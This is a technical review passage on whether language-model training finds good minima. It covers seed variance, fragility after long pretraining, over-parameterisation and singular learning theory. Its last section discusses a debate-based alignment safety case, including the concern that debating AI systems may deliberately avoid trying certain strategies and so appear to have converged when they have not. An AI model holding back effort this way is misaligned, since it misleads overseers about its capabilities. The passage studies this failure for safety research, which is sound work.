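Language models trained with different random seeds mostly reach similar losses. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0027, equivalent to a difference of about 0.3% in the probability given to a typical token. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also reports very low variation, except when a high, constant learning rate (step size) made the loss jump during training and some runs did not fully recover. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was fairly stable across seeds, but most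 benchmark scores varied strongly.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Straight to Zero* | 111 million | 2.2 billion | 20 | 5 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 77 | 8 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million | 6 billion | 120 | 5 |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 300 billion | 21,400 to 730 | 10 for each of 5 sizes |

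Van der Wal and colleagues found unusual benchmark accuracy in only two of their 50 runs. Both models had 410 million parameters, and these were the only runs whose loss had jumped. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports larger gaps in loss between seeds, on the order of 0.01 for a model with 124 million parameters, but this is an average over all of training, not a difference in final loss.

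This evidence makes it unlikely that small language models end up in good or bad minima by chance. There is little evidence for larger models because, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out, repeating their training with new seeds is too expensive.

### A shortfall that all runs share

Agreement between runs does not show that they reached the best attainable loss. Suppose a model has to learn 10,000 small skills, and training has an independent 10% chance of failing on each one. Each failure adds 0.0001 to the loss. The failures then add 0.1 to the loss on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.003, which is about the variation measured between seeds. In a large network, many small traps could therefore raise the loss substantially and by nearly the same amount in every run.

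*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gives an example of training runs that agreed closely even though a lower loss was possible. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different samples of a billion tokens, repeating each sample several times. With a batch size of 256, the loss on new text varied by 0.003 between samples. With a batch size of 64, and a learning rate and number of passes chosen separately for that size, the loss was 0.06 lower on all three.

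Kim and colleagues found a larger gap, also with repeated data. A network with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens, reached a loss of 3.57 on new text. Averaging the predictions of eight such networks lowered it to 3.32. They used the eight networks to generate more text and trained a new network of the original size on the real and generated text together. It reached 3.36, so a network of this size can have much better parameter values. The gap comes at least partly from too little data, so it is not evidence that the first network was in a bad minimum of its training loss.

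Smooth scaling curves leave the same gap in the evidence. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and chess games. They subtracted an estimated lowest loss L₀ from each curve and rescaled the rest. The curves for different sizes then matched more closely than curves from a single model trained with different seeds. Poorly chosen learning rates made the match worse, so the method can reveal a problem that affects some sizes more than others. But L₀ is fitted to the measured losses. If every model's loss were 0.1 too high, the fitted L₀ would also be 0.1 higher, and the curves would match just as well.

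Models with similar losses may also make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds of each Pythia size from 14 to 410 million parameters. The predictions became more alike while the models learned word frequencies, then diverged sharply as the models began to use context. The larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, but those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. A model whose loss equalled the entropy of text would have to predict the true probabilities, so two models that disagree cannot both have reached that loss. But they may be too small to reach it, and each may have learned a different approximation that is as good as its size allows.

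### The loss around a trained model

Most studies of the loss surface around trained language models examine curvature or sensitivity rather than bad minima. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B in random directions. Benchmark scores stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that at least 90% of random directions leave its safety benchmark score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per parameter. A short move in the worst direction destroyed every ability they tested.

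These two results are compatible. Near a minimum, random noise with standard deviation σ in each parameter raises the loss by about ½σ² times the sum of all p curvatures. A move of the same length in the sharpest direction raises it by ½σ² times p times the largest curvature. If a model with 8 billion parameters had 1,000 equally sharp directions and no curvature in the others, a move along one of the sharp directions would raise the loss 8 million times as much as random noise of the same length.

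Chen and colleagues use "basin" in a different sense from the one used so far, for a region where benchmark scores stay stable. These scores count each answer as right or wrong, while the likelihood of the text changes smoothly across the same region. The region's width does not show whether a lower loss exists elsewhere.

### Why longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a purpose such as following instructions. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more tokens, but after instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its scores were up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on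 a reasoning benchmark. The researchers did not see this decline in OLMo-7B pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

In a simpler experiment, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage after longer pretraining. They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns d features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but it also increases the average damage from noise of standard deviation γ by 2dγ²s. Learning a feature weaker than 2dγ² therefore increases the average loss after noise is added. With 100 features and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5.

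This linear network has no bad local minima, by Laurent and von Brecht's theorem. Longer pretraining can therefore make a model more fragile even when the loss landscape is benign in this sense.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the fragility to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce during pretraining. Gradient descent with step size η is unstable in directions where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so smaller steps allow training to settle in sharper regions of the loss landscape. In SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove causation. The amount of data probably matters too, because Springer and colleagues reduced the learning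 rate to zero in all their small models and still found that training on more tokens made them more sensitive.

Watts and colleagues reduced the fragility with sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at the worst point within a small distance of the current parameters, instead of at the parameters themselves. They pretrained a model with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on computer code. Fine-tuning raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.5 with standard pretraining but by only 0.1 with sharpness-aware pretraining. For OLMo-2-1B, a final 50 billion tokens of sharpness-aware training cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Among small models with equal pretraining loss, those trained with the sharpness-aware method still forgot less, so equal pretraining loss does not guarantee equal robustness to later changes.

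### Whether language models count as over-parameterised

These models are not over-parameterised relative to their pretraining data, but it is less clear whether they are over-parameterised relative to the function they are learning. One objection to saying they are is that the world is larger than any model of it, so a network that has to predict everything people write about the world will never have more neurons than it needs. Results about students wider than their teachers would then not apply. Scaling curves support this objection, because larger models keep reaching lower loss. If a model already had more neurons than its target needed, a larger one could reach a lower loss only by being easier to train.

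Researchers can remove many parameters from trained networks with little loss of accuracy, and this redundancy is the usual argument for still calling language models over-parameterised. But redundancy after training is a weaker property than having spare neurons that can open a way out of a bad minimum, because a model can contain many parameters that barely matter and still be too small for its target. Chen and colleagues also suggest that wide stable regions come from over-parameterisation, although Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of one of their models, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

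A network smaller than its target may also have a benign landscape. The narrow quadratic student networks that Martin and colleagues studied learned their teacher's strongest directions, even though they could not reproduce the whole teacher. Nobody has proved anything similar for transformers trained on text.

A model can have fewer parameters than tokens in pretraining but more in fine-tuning. The model that Watts and colleagues trained on 192 billion tokens had 3,200 tokens per parameter in pretraining. Its fine-tuning runs used at most 10 million tokens, so there were at least six parameters per token. Theorems about fitting the training data exactly are therefore more relevant to fine-tuning, though most assume that training starts from random weights rather than pretrained ones.

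### Do flat directions survive unlimited data?

A related dispute concerns singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe founded. It studies minima where some changes to the parameters leave the network's function unchanged. Its main quantity, the learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. That volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. For a quadratic bowl in p dimensions, λ is p/2, and flat directions make it smaller.

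According to the blog post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, papers in this field often state that neural networks remain singular with unlimited data and that λ controls how well they generalise. The post disputes this using the example of a network with one input, 128 hidden neurons and 256 parameters, which learns to output zero. If all 128 output weights are zero, the input weights can take any values, so λ is 64 instead of 128.

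With n examples, training can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n. Most of the ways this network can deviate from zero change the loss too little to detect with a realistic dataset. The measured coefficient therefore starts far below 64 and grows roughly like the square of log n, reaching 64 only with an astronomically large dataset. At any realistic dataset size, the network looks much flatter than the theory's limit predicts, and the exact singularity does not explain the difference.

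The post leaves the question of whether practical networks are singular with unlimited data for a sequel, but it suggests that exact singularities tend to disappear in less tidy problems. Some flat directions survive, such as those that only rescale a ReLU neuron's input weights against its output weight, but they do not help a network escape a bad minimum. The more useful ones, which come from spare neurons, survive only if the target needs fewer neurons than the network has. A direction may also have a slope too slight to detect with 15 trillion tokens, which would help explain why models tolerate random noise but would not rule out bad minima.

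### A safety argument that needs good convergence

Bad minima matter for AI safety when an argument for trusting a system assumes that training has found the best solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for the UK AI Security Institute. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a human or a simulated human judges them, and training rewards the winner. The aim is to make honesty the best strategy even when people cannot check the answer themselves.

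The safety case requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither system could do much better by switching to any other policy. Buhl and colleagues divide this into three claims:

1. Such an equilibrium exists for systems with realistic computing power.
2. Training has reached a local equilibrium, which developers could support by showing that further training brings little improvement.
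3. The local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

For the third claim, they list a local minimum as a possible failure and say they have no good evidence against it. They think it more likely that the systems deliberately avoid trying certain strategies, but describe this as mostly a hunch.

The theorems about loss landscapes concern one fixed loss, so they do not directly fill this gap. In debate, each system's loss depends on what the other does, so its loss landscape changes whenever its opponent learns. Suppose one player chooses x to make xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, and neither player faces a bad local minimum, because each player's loss is linear in its own variable. But if both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, which multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, their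 distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 140 steps.

One question in the institute's research agenda on learning theory is whether some critical learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium. A more practical check is to hold one system fixed and keep training the other against it, which Buhl and colleagues propose as a way to detect avoided strategies. The system still training then has a fixed objective, and if it gains a lot, the pair was not at an equilibrium. If it gains nothing, the pair may still not be at an equilibrium, because that system may be stuck in a local minimum. Repeating the check with new seeds would help only if some runs escaped. If every run missed the same hard-to-find counterargument, the pair would wrongly appear to have converged.
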